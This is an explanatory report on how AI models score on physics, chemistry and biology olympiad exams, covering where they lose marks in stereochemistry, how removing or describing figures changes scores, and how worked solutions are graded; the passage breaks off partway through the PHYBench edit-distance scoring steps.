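Both margins are tiny. In the HiPhO study, the same model scored 22.7 on the same physics exam paper, which is gold by that study's threshold but not by this one's. Cautiously read, these results suggest that on theory problems it could not have memorised, the best model of mid-2025 did about as well as a typical gold medallist in physics and a borderline gold medallist in chemistry.

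### Huawei at the 2026 physics olympiad

Huawei's AI assistant, Celia, scored 28.6 out of 30 on the IPhO 2026 theory exam, according to Qianlong's *华为小艺在国际物理奥赛 IPhO 2026高分超出理论金牌线，展现硬核物理推理实力* (2026). The article describes the entry as official, with the same problems and marking standards as for the students. It also quotes a statement, attributed to the IPhO secretariat, calling the result "a historic milestone" and the first successful participation of generative AI in the theory competition.

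The article reads like company publicity, and Qianlong reposted it from another site. The score and the endorsement therefore rest on Huawei's account, not on results published by the organisers. The article says Celia was well above the gold threshold but does not state what the threshold was, how long Celia had, how many attempts it made or whether people helped it.

RedNote said, according to GMA Network, that the organisers of the 2026 mathematics olympiad graded the companies' solutions and that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention.

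Celia's score is nevertheless believable, because six publicly available models scored 29.75 on the same exam in ScienceArena. This doesn't show that they are better than Celia, because the graders were different. When several models graded the same Gemini 3.5 Flash answers to that exam, the totals they gave differed by up to two points.

### What a medal-level score is worth

A medal-level score means that a model's written solutions would earn as many theory marks as those of some of the best students in the world. These marks cover long derivations as well as final answers.

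Models mostly work under easier conditions than contestants. A contestant has five hours for the whole theory paper, has to decide which problems to attempt first and gets one try. In ScienceArena, the model had no overall time limit, and when it returned an empty or incomplete reply, the researchers asked again up to five times. On some drawing tasks, markers gave GPT-5 credit for describing the right picture in words. A contestant has one advantage in being able to go back and correct an earlier subpart after noticing that a later one makes no sense.

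It matters more that models don't take the practical exam. At the 2026 IChO, the contestant in 41st place won the last gold with 32.36 points in theory. The contestant in 42nd place scored seven points more in theory but did worse in the laboratory and won silver. Students' theory and practical scores have a correlation of 0.72, so a good theory score is a reason to expect good laboratory work from a student. It is no reason to expect it from a language model, which has never done any laboratory work.

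GPT-5.5's 55.1 theory points alone would have placed it just above the silver threshold of 54.77. It would have needed about 13 of the 40 practical points for gold, and the average contestant got 25.

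## Where do models lose marks in chemistry?

Models do fairly well on chemistry calculations and much worse on questions about molecular structure. Zhao and colleagues had a language model sort ScienceArena's questions by subfield, then calculated the share of points the tested models earned in each.

| Chemistry subfield | Points earned | Answers graded |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical chemistry and spectroscopy | 86.6% | 60 |
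| Physical chemistry | 78.4% | 719 |
| Organic structures | 71.8% | 419 |
| Inorganic and coordination chemistry | 56.8% | 383 |
| Stereochemistry | 34.7% | 187 |

Physical chemistry deals with quantities such as energies and reaction rates, so its questions resemble physics problems. Stereochemistry is the study of how a molecule's atoms are arranged in space. The last column counts the fourteen models' answers separately, so the stereochemistry score is based on only about 13 questions. Its exact value is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the 44-point gap.

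Models earned 63.3 percent of the points on chemistry questions that depend on a figure and 83.1 percent on the rest. In physics, the difference was only two percentage points. Misread drawings can explain only part of the chemistry gap, because in four of the five chemistry exams every model received written descriptions instead of figures.

### One molecule as a drawing and as text

Butan-2-ol is a chain of four carbon atoms with an OH group (an oxygen and a hydrogen) on the second. Its structural formula, the usual drawing of a molecule, shows which atoms are bonded to each other.

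The drawing may also have to show depth. The second carbon has four different neighbours: the OH group, a hydrogen atom, a one-carbon group and a two-carbon group. They point to the corners of a tetrahedron and can be arranged in two ways, which are mirror images that no rotation can turn into each other, like a left and a right hand. Such a carbon is called a stereocentre. A solid wedge shows a bond pointing towards the viewer, and a hashed wedge shows one pointing away, so switching the OH group's wedge from solid to hashed gives a different molecule.

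Chemists call the two forms R and S. They rank the four neighbours by fixed rules (here OH, the two-carbon group, the one-carbon group, hydrogen) and look at the molecule with the lowest-ranked one pointing away. The form is R if the other three run clockwise from highest to lowest rank, and S if they run anticlockwise. A molecule with n stereocentres can have up to 2ⁿ forms, so one with six can have up to 64, and an exam question often accepts only one.

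SMILES represents a molecule as a line of text. Butan-2-ol is `CC(O)CC`, where C is carbon, O is oxygen and the round brackets enclose a branch. Software fills in the hydrogens. The code uses @ signs to specify the mirror-image form, so `C[C@H](O)CC` is S and `C[C@@H](O)CC` is R. A single @ means that the stereocentre's other neighbours, seen from the atom written just before it, run anticlockwise in the order they are listed.

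The sign depends on the order in which the atoms are written, while R and S depend on the chemical ranking. If someone writes the molecule from the other end, as `CC[C@H](O)C`, the same single @ now describes the R form. *MolecularIQ* (2026) includes an answer in which a model took R and S from the signs without working out the ranking, and found only four of the five R centres. Larger molecules are harder still. In *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025), a model trained for chemistry handled more than 98 percent of simple, single stereocentres correctly but made substantially more errors with adjacent stereocentres and rings.

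Olympiad questions often ask for a drawing as the answer. A model that produces only text has to write the molecule in a notation such as SMILES or describe it in words. Benchmark builders can avoid this by using multiple-choice questions or rewriting the drawing tasks.

### Two decades of US olympiad exams

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses 473 multiple-choice questions from the local and national exams of the US National Chemistry Olympiad between 1999 and 2025. Each question has four options and a picture, such as a table, chart, molecular structure or laboratory apparatus. The set excludes the open-ended and laboratory parts of the exams.

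The standard prompt contained the question, the options and an instruction to reply with a letter and no explanation. Of the 40 models, GPT-5 scored highest with 93.2 percent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (91.0) and o3 (90.2). GPT-4o scored 48.6 percent and the best open model 58.2 percent. Two models specialised in chemistry scored about 30 percent, a little above guessing. In *AI vs. the Olympiad*, an article about the study, the researchers suggest that such models are good at narrow tasks like converting structures to SMILES but lack broader reasoning.

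Molecular structures were not especially hard in this format. GPT-5 got about 90 percent of structure questions right, compared with at least 97 percent of table questions. GPT-4.1 did better on structures (about 64 percent) than on tables (about 52 percent). Picking the right structure out of four is evidently much easier than producing one.

Cui and colleagues also removed the pictures. In a separate experiment, they asked models to solve each question step by step before choosing an answer. The results for the local exams were as follows.

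| Model | Letter only | Step by step | Change without the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.9% | 33.8% | +2.4 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.3% | 74.6% | −9.3 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.9% | at most 1.1 points higher | −33.3 points |
| o4-mini | 87.7% | at most 1.1 points higher | −35.8 points |

According to the study's abstract, removing the image sometimes improves accuracy. Pictures may distract small models, as the researchers suggest, but the evidence is thin. A gain of 2.4 points is five questions out of 204, for a model that was already not far above guessing. The stronger models clearly needed the pictures.

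Step-by-step prompting has a much larger effect. GPT-4.1-mini gained 26 points on the local exams and 20 on the national ones. The standard prompt had forbidden any working, which hurt a model that reasons in its reply. GPT-5-nano and o4-mini reason before they reply, so the change of prompt made little difference to them. GPT-4.1-mini had the same images under both prompts, so many of its original errors can't have come from an inability to read the images.

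To find out which parts of a picture mattered, Cui and colleagues slid a black square of 56 by 56 pixels across it and recorded how the model's confidence in its answer changed at each position:

drop = log p(answer, whole picture) − log p(answer, picture with the square).

A large drop in confidence means the hidden part supported the answer. On one stereochemistry question, the model chose a wrong option under the standard prompt, and its answer depended mainly on a small area around one methyl group (a carbon with three hydrogens). With step-by-step prompting, it chose the right option, and its confidence depended on several groups around the stereocentre.

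The researchers conclude that working in steps makes a model compare the visual evidence more broadly, but one picture isn't enough to establish that. They also found that confidence rose on questions the model got right under both prompts. However, a model that has just written an argument for option C is likely to give C a high probability, whether or not it made better use of the image.

### The 2025 olympiad without drawing

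*ChemLabs on ChemO* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) keeps the open-ended questions. Its benchmark, ChemO, contains the nine theory problems from the 2025 IChO, split into 59 subquestions. For the seventeen that ask for a structure, an instruction such as "Draw the structure of A" is changed to a request for the SMILES code of A. A program then rebuilds the molecule from the reply and compares it with the reference. If the answer is butanone, for example, the code is `CC(=O)CC`, but any other valid SMILES code for butanone also counts.

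ChemO also has optional visual aids, which the model receives alongside the exam's original figures. Chemists redrew the molecules in the figures and exported them as SMILES codes, and the aids list these codes with the reagents and conditions of each reaction. If a model does much better with the aids, it was probably having trouble reading the figures.

The team tested four models with and without the aids, both alone and in a multi-agent system. In that system, one copy of the model splits up the problem, other copies solve the parts, and two more check the chemistry and the logic and can send a solution back for revision.

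| Model | Alone | With agents | With visual aids | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.6 | 75.4 | 80.3 | 93.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.2 | 70.9 | 84.2 | 93.2 |
| o3 | 59.0 | 64.4 | 76.6 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 59.6 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 78.3 |

The aids raised average scores by 6 to 20 points, and the agents alone raised them by 1 to 7. Results varied widely between problems. All four models got nearly full marks on the physical chemistry problems without help. On a problem about rearranging a plant compound, o3 scored 0.3 out of 9 alone and 6.6 with the aids. Gemini gained 23 points from the aids and agents together, 15 of them on a single problem about lantern-shaped palladium compounds that is worth 29 percent of the marks.

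Xu and colleagues compare these scores with an estimated gold threshold of 75. They took the mean (43.91) and standard deviation (24.26) of the 2021 exam, assumed a bell curve, and calculated where the top tenth would begin (43.91 + 1.28 × 24.26 ≈ 75). If Zhao and colleagues are right to put the threshold at 61 percent of the points, this estimate is too high for 2025, and Gemini and Claude would be above gold without any help. Whichever threshold is right, the score of 93.6 is a poor comparison with contestants' scores, because nobody translates the figures for contestants.

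### Do the rewritten tasks test the same skill?

Models that write SMILES codes instead of drawing structures still face the main difficulty of working out what the molecule is, but they also need a skill that contestants don't. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, asked ten models to translate the common names of compounds into other notations. Depending on the model, 44.5 to 78.8 percent of the systematic names were correct, but only 29.4 to 56.6 percent of the SMILES codes. A systematic name also specifies the structure, so some models probably knew a molecule's structure but still wrote its code incorrectly.

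Other changes make a task easier. In one IChO question, contestants circle the stereocentres in a drawing and label each as R or S. In ChemO, the model receives the molecule's SMILES code and has to list the numbered carbons with their labels. The code already marks the stereocentres with @ signs, so the model only has to work out the labels, though this may be harder from a code than from a drawing.

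Chemistry experts judged the rewritten tasks equivalent to the originals, but the study reports no trial in which students did both versions. The closest check is a comparison with ScienceArena, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61 percent on the same exam, against 70.6 percent on ChemO. The two tests differ in other ways, including the use of figures, the grading and possibly the weight of each problem. Still, a model's ChemO score is probably somewhat higher than the score an olympiad marker would give it.

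### An aldol reaction with the groups in the wrong places

On one question from that exam, a model can identify the reaction and still get no marks. The question involves an Evans aldol reaction and is part of a problem about making the drug rapamycin.

An aldol reaction joins two molecules through a new carbon–carbon bond. One is usually an aldehyde, which has a carbon double-bonded to oxygen at the end of its chain. The other is an enolate, a reactive form of a similar compound, and one of its carbons bonds to the aldehyde's double-bonded carbon. Both of these carbons can become stereocentres, so the product can have up to four spatial arrangements. In the Evans version, chemists attach a bulky ring, called an auxiliary, that blocks one side of the enolate and so favours one of the four.

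The question asks contestants to find the favoured arrangement with the Zimmerman–Traxler model, in which six atoms form a temporary chair-shaped ring during the reaction. They must identify the groups on the given enolate and aldehyde, place each group correctly on the ring, and draw the resulting product.

Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised the reaction and explained it fluently, but it used a generic textbook enolate instead of the one in the question and put the groups in the wrong positions. It received 0 out of 15 points for the chair and 0 out of 4 for the product. Swapping two groups at a stereocentre inverts it, so even a correctly shaped chair gives the wrong molecule if the groups are misplaced.

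Olympiad medallists who marked older models' answers to the same exam noted similar failures. In one subquestion, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the given molecular formula might contain a typo, then used the wrong carbon skeleton. In another, its account of the reactions was partly reasonable, but it kept using a skeleton of two fused rings where the problem required three. It got no points for the three molecules that depended on that skeleton.

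### Misread drawings, bad spatial reasoning or the limits of text?

Misread drawings do not seem to be the main reason models lose marks in chemistry. In *ChemArgus*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models the same difficult problems in two versions, one with images and one with accurate written descriptions instead. On whole problems, four models scored 6.5 to 7.7 points higher with descriptions, while the other three did about as well or slightly better with images. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on both versions, with 53.8 percent from images and 61.5 percent from descriptions, so the descriptions recovered about eight of the 46 points it had lost.

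In a smaller comparison, ScienceArena tested models on four chemistry subquestions that depend on images. Models averaged 53.7 percent with the image, 48.7 percent with a careful description of it and 17.7 percent with neither. They needed the information in the image, but still lost about half the marks when given it in either form.

The larger gains from ChemO's visual aids fit this evidence less well. The models were older and may have been worse at reading drawings. Some of the gain may also come from easier writing, since a model that receives a starting molecule in SMILES can edit that string to write its answer.

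Text also has limits as a way to represent chemical structures. In *ChemVTS-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to convert the structures in 445 school chemistry questions to SMILES but succeeded for only 95, partly because the questions include crystal lattices and other structures that SMILES can't express well. In ScienceArena, the medallists often gave no marks for descriptions too vague for them to reconstruct a single molecule, even if the chemical terms were relevant. Some of those models may have identified the right molecule but lost marks because they described it too vaguely.

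Hu and colleagues go further and call SMILES the main bottleneck. Scores on the questions that require a SMILES answer account for about 82 percent of the variation in their models' total scores. But those are also the questions that require working out a structure, so the result doesn't show whether models struggle with writing SMILES or with the chemistry itself.

The aldol error is easier to interpret, and most likely came from faulty reasoning about the particular molecule. Gemini received that exam as text, so it had no drawing to misread, though the description could have been unclear. It also gave definite but wrong positions for the groups. The wrong carbon skeletons also suggest faulty reasoning, because the answers were specific enough for the markers to identify the errors.

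Newer models can handle three-dimensional structure fairly well with the help of software. In *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 300 chemical drawings and asked for the 3D coordinates of every atom. Their benchmark, MolDraft, lets models run code and inspect what they have built. A program then checks the atoms, bonds and stereocentres.

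On MolDraft, GPT-6 Astra got 85.0 percent of the molecules right, GPT-6.1 Sol 80.7 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 60.0 percent. On average, the nine models solved 69 percent of the natural products, many of which have several stereocentres, but only 51 percent of the structures from research papers, most of which contain a metal. The results show that the best models can usually work out a molecule's three-dimensional structure from the wedges in a drawing. MolDraft involves no reactions, though, so a high score doesn't show that a model could solve the aldol question.

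One failure on MolDraft combined misreading with bad reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a program to build malayamycin A, a natural product with six stereocentres, from a drawing. The program included the wedges at only four stereocentres and missed the two bold bonds that defined the others. The model then built all four combinations for the remaining two and kept the one with the lowest calculated energy, although a molecule's stability doesn't indicate which form was drawn. Its answer had one stereocentre the wrong way round. GPT-6 Astra read the bold bonds correctly and got all six right.

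## Do models use the picture?

A model can often answer a question about a picture without using the picture. The text may repeat what the picture shows, the answer options may reveal the solution, or general knowledge may be enough. The model may also have memorized the question from its training data.

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng et al., 2024) describes two such questions from MMMU, the university-level benchmark. One shows a virus infecting a bacterium and asks for the labels of the five stages. Llama-3-70B, which can't take images, replied that it did not see the image and then chose the right option, the only one that listed the stages in their usual order. The other shows a cartoon about the Grange, an American farmers' organisation, and asks which group supported it most strongly, to which "Western farmers" is the obvious answer even without the cartoon.

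Questions that models can answer without the picture are common. For *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) took 23,250 items from 18 image benchmarks and gave five of the smaller recent models only the text, eight times per item. The models averaged 51.2 percent on MMMU and 66.7 percent on AI2D, which consists of school science diagrams. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent. The researchers discarded 40.7 percent of the items because the models answered them correctly too often without the image.

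### Taking the picture away

A modality ablation tests a model on the same item with the picture, with a description of the picture, or with neither. Researchers have added other variants, and each comparison isolates something different.

| Comparison | What a difference shows | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and text, or text alone | How much the picture adds | The model may refuse to answer, or assume the textbook version of the problem |
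| Picture, or a written description | Whether the model gets as much from a drawing as from words | The description may leave something out, or do part of the solver's work |
| Full item, or the item without its question | How far the options give the answer away | The picture may suggest what the question was |
| Picture and text, or one screenshot of both | Whether reading the question from an image costs marks | Small print and poor image quality |

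(*Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, includes the variant without the question.)

*Look on Demand* (2026) used 232 ScienceQA questions from grades 8 to 12, each with a picture and a hint (a passage of background text). Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 92.7 percent with both the picture and the hint, 68.1 percent without the picture, and 57.3 percent with only the question and the options. The loss can be larger on harder material. When Cui and colleagues removed the pictures from chemistry olympiad questions, o4-mini lost 36 points.

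In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 models answered 1,116 science questions with and without the images. Without them, average accuracy fell from 35.5 to 21.0 percent, but only 9.2 percent of replies to the text-only questions stated that a necessary image was missing. The gap between the best and worst models also shrank, from 38.6 to 18.5 points, so a good part of the better models' lead depended on the images.

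### Moving facts into the diagram

*MathVerse* (2024) moves facts from the text into the diagram one kind at a time. Suppose a problem reads: "D is a point on side BC of triangle ABC. AD is perpendicular to BC. AD is 4 and BC is 6. What is the area of the triangle?" *MathVerse* calls the first sentence descriptive information, which is easy to see in the drawing. The second is an implicit property, which takes a closer look to see. The third gives the essential conditions, the measurements needed to calculate that the area is 12.

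Annotators rewrote each problem in six versions. The table shows how often college students and GPT-4V, the best model in the study, gave the correct final answer on a sample of 788 problems.

| Version | In the text, besides the question | In the image | Students | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text dominant | Description, properties, measurements | Diagram | 71.2% | 54.7% |
| Text lite | Properties, measurements | Diagram | 70.9% | 41.4% |
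| Text only | Description, properties, measurements | No image | 41.7% | 48.7% |
| Vision intensive | Measurements | Diagram | 61.4% | 34.9% |
| Vision dominant | Properties | Diagram with measurements | 68.3% | 34.4% |
| Vision only | No text, not even the question | Everything | 66.7% | 31.6% |

The text-lite version leaves out only facts that are visible in the drawing. This lowered the students' scores by 0.3 points and GPT-4V's by 13.3. Removing the drawing and keeping the full text lowered the students' scores by 29.5 points and GPT-4V's by only 6.0. GPT-4V evidently relied more on a written description than on a drawing of the same facts.

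When the text no longer stated the implicit properties, the students lost 9.5 points and GPT-4V lost 6.5. The students may have lost more because careful solvers don't assume that an angle is a right angle just because it looks like one.

*MathVerse* became known for the more surprising finding that some models did better without the diagram. Qwen-VL-Max gained 5.1 points and InternLM-XComposer2 gained 5.6, but on a combined score in which GPT-4V's grading of the intermediate steps counts for 70 percent. On final answers alone, both models did worse without the diagram. Qwen-VL-Max fell from 30.7 to 28.9 percent, and InternLM-XComposer2 fell from 22.3 to 16.5. The evidence that diagrams harmed these models is therefore weak, although the models clearly benefited little from them.

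### More options and a screenshot

Yue, Zheng and colleagues built MMMU-Pro by making MMMU harder in three steps. They first had four text-only models each try every question ten times without the image, and removed a question if at least three of the models got it right more than five times. They then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions. EMMA used a stricter filter, which gave the models captions.

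They then raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o wrote the new options and Claude 3.5 filtered them. People then reviewed the options and discarded another 70 questions. Finally, annotators displayed each of the 1,730 questions on a screen and took a screenshot or photo, so that the model received the question, the options and the figure as a single image.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LLaVA-OneVision-72B |
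|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMMU (validation set) | 69.1% | 68.3% | 56.8% |
| After the filter, usually 4 options | 64.7% | 63.7% | 52.3% |
| Usually 10 options | 54.0% | 55.0% | 38.0% |
| Whole question as one image | 49.7% | 48.0% | 24.0% |

The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the last two rows, which puts GPT-4o about 17 points below its MMMU score. Most of that drop has little to do with vision, since the filter lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.4 points and the extra options lowered it by another 10.7. If GPT-4o guessed at random on the questions it couldn't solve, it solved about 53 percent of them with four options and 47 percent with ten, so guessing explains a little under half of the 10.7-point drop. Wrong options that resemble the right one probably explain much of the rest.

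GPT-4o scored another 4.3 points lower on the screenshots, even though it could read them. When asked to copy out the question, it produced text 92 percent similar to the original, and telling it to do this before answering barely changed its score. LLaVA-OneVision-72B copied nearly as well (88 percent) but lost 14 points. GPT-4o's replies to screenshots were also shorter, with more description and less analysis.

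The effect of screenshots varies by model. On Ruan and colleagues' Chinese school questions, Claude Sonnet 4 lost 5.3 points with screenshots, although the commercial models as a group lost nothing.

The best models have since passed 90 percent on MMMU-Pro, above the estimated 85.4 percent for the strongest human experts. Nobody tested people on MMMU-Pro, so the human figures are estimated from how experts did on the original MMMU.

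This kind of filter also becomes less effective over time, because newer models know more and can answer more questions from the text alone. Yuan and colleagues kept only 15.7 percent of the MMMU items they started with. On the remaining MMMU and MMMU-Pro items combined, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.2 percent and GPT-5 scored 60.9 percent. The researchers had also removed items that nearly every model solved, so these scores don't purely measure visual ability.

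### Essential and optional figures

SeePhys leaves the questions unchanged and compares problems that physics experts labelled vision-essential with those they labelled vision-optional. Xiang and colleagues gave models each problem in four forms: text with the picture, text with a caption written by o4-mini, text alone, and text and picture rendered as one image.

| | Picture and text | Caption and text | Text only | One image |
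|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vision-essential problems* | | | | |
| o4-mini | 46.5% | 40.5% | 29.9% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0% | 40.3% | 32.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.9% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 20.2% |
| *Vision-optional problems* | | | | |
| o4-mini | 68.4% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 64.4% | 68.6% | 39.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.8% | 47.6% | 23.6% | 41.6% |

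Without the picture, o4-mini lost 16.6 points on the essential problems and 1.7 on the optional ones, roughly as expected from the labels. But it solved 29.9 percent of the problems labelled essential, almost two thirds of its score when it had the picture. SeePhys has no answer options, so lucky guesses can't explain this. The experts may have mislabelled some problems. In others, the model may have correctly assumed the standard arrangement, such as a block on a slope with a pulley at the top. Some of the problems may also have been in its training data.

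Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 30 points lower without the picture on problems whose text contained everything needed to solve them. Xiang and colleagues suggest that even an unnecessary diagram helps a model understand the situation. Another possible explanation is that Claude sometimes declined to answer when the text mentioned a figure it hadn't received. Adding a caption with no essential information restored 24 of the 30 points, which fits either explanation.

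Gemini 2.5 Pro did very badly when the whole problem was given as one image. It lost 33 points on the vision-optional problems, which can be solved from the wording alone, so misreading diagrams can't explain most of that loss. The researchers attribute it to poor recognition of text in images. GPT-4o did not have this problem on MMMU-Pro, which suggests that low scores on screenshots can have different causes in different models.

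The gap between o4-mini's performance with the picture and with the text alone was especially large for diagrams of circuits, waves and coordinate systems, which usually show connections or values that the text leaves out.

### Twelve olympiad subquestions

A model wrote the SeePhys captions, so they may have left out details the solver needed. Zhao and colleagues ran a more careful experiment as part of ScienceArena. They chose 12 subquestions that depend on an image, four each from the IPhO 2025, the IChO 2025 and the IBO 2023. Twelve vision-capable routes (each one model reached through a particular interface) answered every subquestion four times with the original image, four times with a checked description of it, and four times with no visual information. Three language models graded the physics and chemistry answers.

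| | Image | Description | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 subquestions | 72.75% | 71.73% | 49.85% |
| Physics | 78.8% | 81.6% | 55.5% |
| Chemistry | 53.7% | 48.7% | 17.7% |
| Biology | 85.8% | 85.0% | 76.5% |

The models clearly needed the information in the pictures, since they scored 22.9 points higher with the image than without it (95 percent interval 20.0 to 25.8). A good description recovered about 96 percent of that gain, and the remaining difference of one point could easily be chance. Models still lost 28 percent of the marks when they had a reliable description, so most of the marks they lost with the image were probably due to errors in knowledge or reasoning.

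Chemistry was the only science where models scored measurably higher with the image than with the description, by 5.0 points (0.6 to 9.6). This may be because some structures are hard to put into words. In biology, models got three quarters of the marks without the figure, but random guessing earns half the marks on true-or-false statements.

Twelve subquestions can't show how much pictures matter in olympiads generally. Zhao and colleagues chose them because they depend on images, so the 22.9 points don't measure how many marks in a whole exam depend on figures. Another set of graphs and apparatus drawings might be harder to describe. The intervals are surprisingly narrow, given that the image added 9 points in biology and 36 in chemistry. They probably reflect differences between models and attempts more than how the results would vary with 12 other subquestions. All three exams were public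 before most of these models came out, so memorization may have raised the scores without images.

The comparison also assumes the hardest part of seeing is already done, because someone has to write the description. Zhao and colleagues propose having one model describe the figure and a text-only model solve the problem. This would work only as well as the first model reads the figure.

### Easy pictures and hard exams

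Models do misread simple pictures. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam to visual errors. In 31 percent of all wrong answers the model misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, and in 23 percent it miscounted objects. Many were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. One of the tested models sorted the errors, but a second model agreed with it on the cause in 84 percent of cases and attributed 72 percent of wrong answers to visual errors.

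People got 90.8 percent of the starting questions in the final set right, typically in about a minute each. They struggled with different things from the models. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on vision (84 percent) and worst on mathematics and rule-following (76 percent). On the final set, the models averaged 98 percent on mathematics and rule-following and 83 percent on vision.

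Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. The benchmark's strictest measure requires all 16 answers to be correct, four to a question and four to each of three close variants. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision. This would be expected if the error occurs before the reasoning starts, since more reasoning can't recover visual details the model has already lost, such as which lines cross.

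The measure exaggerates how often models fail, because a model with a 98 percent chance of being right on each attempt would pass only about 72 percent of these tests. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 90.2 percent of the vision tests, so the weakness is shrinking.

Other recent tests show that perception is uneven. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which divides seeing into 21 basic abilities, no model scored above 27.5 percent on counting, although GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of the abilities. *FlowBench* (2026) has questions about where objects are in a real scene, including after something moves. GPT-6 Astra got 94.2 percent right on relations such as left and right, against 87.2 percent for people, and led by 14 points on judgements of whether something is within a certain distance. (People and models answered different subsets, so these comparisons are only rough.)

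A model can fail such tests and still get a gold-level score in an olympiad, partly because many olympiad scores can be earned without seeing anything. On the four 2026 papers in ScienceArena, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 87.8 percent working entirely from text, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.5 percent with the original pages. DeepSeek worked from descriptions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had drafted and reviewers had corrected where needed.

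Olympiad figures also tend to be easier to read than a photograph of keys on a ring. Most are clean line drawings with labels, and the text often names the same points and quantities. A solver who knows physics can sometimes tell from the equations that a reading of the figure must be wrong. When a model misreads a figure, the rubric often limits how many marks it loses, as it did when GPT-5 misread a curve on the IPhO paper.

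Some errors that look visual have other causes. One IBO question concerns experiments on how a lack of nutrients affects a single-celled alga. Six leading models averaged 2.83 marks out of 5 on it, and models often confused the treatments that changed the proportions of the alga's life stages. In the main test, models received that exam as text, so they appear to have confused the experimental results without a graph to misread.

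### When a score measures seeing

A multimodal score measures seeing to the extent that it depends on details found only in the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) uses questions that depend almost entirely on such details. It rewrote existing questions, in one version directly from the image, and six open models then got only about 1 to 9 percent right without the image. By contrast, a model can score 67 percent on AI2D without seeing the diagrams.

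Most science benchmarks are somewhere in between. Even on the vision-essential half-solved problems of SeePhys, o4-mini's score of 46.5 fell by only about 17 points when the picture was removed. If a newer model scores ten points higher on such a test, it may read diagrams better or just be better at physics. Its text-only score on the same questions helps to tell these apart. If that score also rises by ten points, the improvement is probably in knowledge or reasoning.

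A model's score can drop sharply without the picture even if the model is poor at visual reasoning. Many figures contain a table or a few labelled values, and once the model has copied these out, the rest of the problem is text. One test is to replace the picture with an accurate description. If the score stays the same, the model can read that kind of figure about as well as it reads words, and most of its remaining errors have other causes. If the score rises, difficulty reading the picture was lowering it, as it was for four of the seven models on the ChemArgus chemistry problems.

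## How is a worked solution graded?

The grading method can change a score as much as the choice of questions does. On the free-response questions in OmniPhys, for example, all-or-nothing marking cut GPT-5.2's score by more than half.

Any grader can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Simple programs mostly make the second error. Language models handle unusual notation better but are more likely to accept a wrong answer that sounds right.

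### Letters, numbers and formulas

The simplest method checks whether the model's final answer exactly matches the reference answer. This works well for multiple-choice letters, although it accepts lucky guesses and correct letters reached by faulty reasoning. With longer answers, it also rejects correct ones because of their format. Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PHYBench*, report that scores on 500 of the MATH competition problems depended on details such as whether a model included the unit. After correcting for format, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had every answer right.

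A grader can accept a numerical answer that is close enough to the reference. *Physics Reasoner* (2024), a method for solving physics problems, allows a difference of 4 percent on one of its tests. This tolerance allows for rounding, but it can also accept answers based on the wrong physics. The classical formula for kinetic energy, mv²/2, gives a result about 3 percent too low for a particle moving at a fifth of the speed of light, so an answer that ignores relativity would pass.

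A tight tolerance rejects careful solutions that round an intermediate result or read a value from a graph. Instead of using a single cut-off, *PhysicsSolutionAgent* (2026) scores answers from 0 to 5, giving 5 to an answer within 1 percent of the reference and 4 to one within 5 percent. Tolerance doesn't solve the problem of differing units, though. A program that compares only the numbers will reject 600 nanometres when the reference is 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ metres.

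When the answer is a formula, a computer algebra program can rearrange it and the reference answer to check whether they are equal. It accepts 2(a + b) for 2a + 2b, which an exact match would reject. When it wrongly rejects an answer, the cause is mostly a formula it can't parse or rounding. *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the reference is −10⁹α/(2ω ln 3) and the model's answer is −4.557 × 10⁸ α/ω. The reference works out to about −4.551 × 10⁸ α/ω, so the two differ by only 0.1 percent, but they are not algebraically equal.

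A grader that uses computer algebra rarely accepts a wrong formula, but it can if it makes simplifying assumptions. For example, the PHYBench grader assumes that every symbol is positive, so it treats q and √(q²) as equal, even though they have opposite signs when q is a negative charge.

### Partial credit for a formula

PHYBench has 500 physics problems, all text, from high school to olympiad level. Each answer is a single formula, and plain accuracy gives nothing for a formula with one wrong coefficient. Qiu and colleagues therefore added the Expression Edit Distance (EED) score, which measures how far a wrong formula is from the right one. It works as follows:

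1. The program takes the formula that the model marked as its final answer and converts it from typesetting code into the format of SymPy, a computer algebra package.
2. It simplifies this formula and the reference, and gives 100 points if they are equal.
3. If they differ, it represents each formula as a tree, in which every number, symbol, function and operation is a node.
4. It finds the smallest number of edits that turn the reference tree into the model's tree. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one node.
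5. It divides the number of edits by the number of nodes in the reference tree. The result, r, determines the score:

- score = 100 if r = 0
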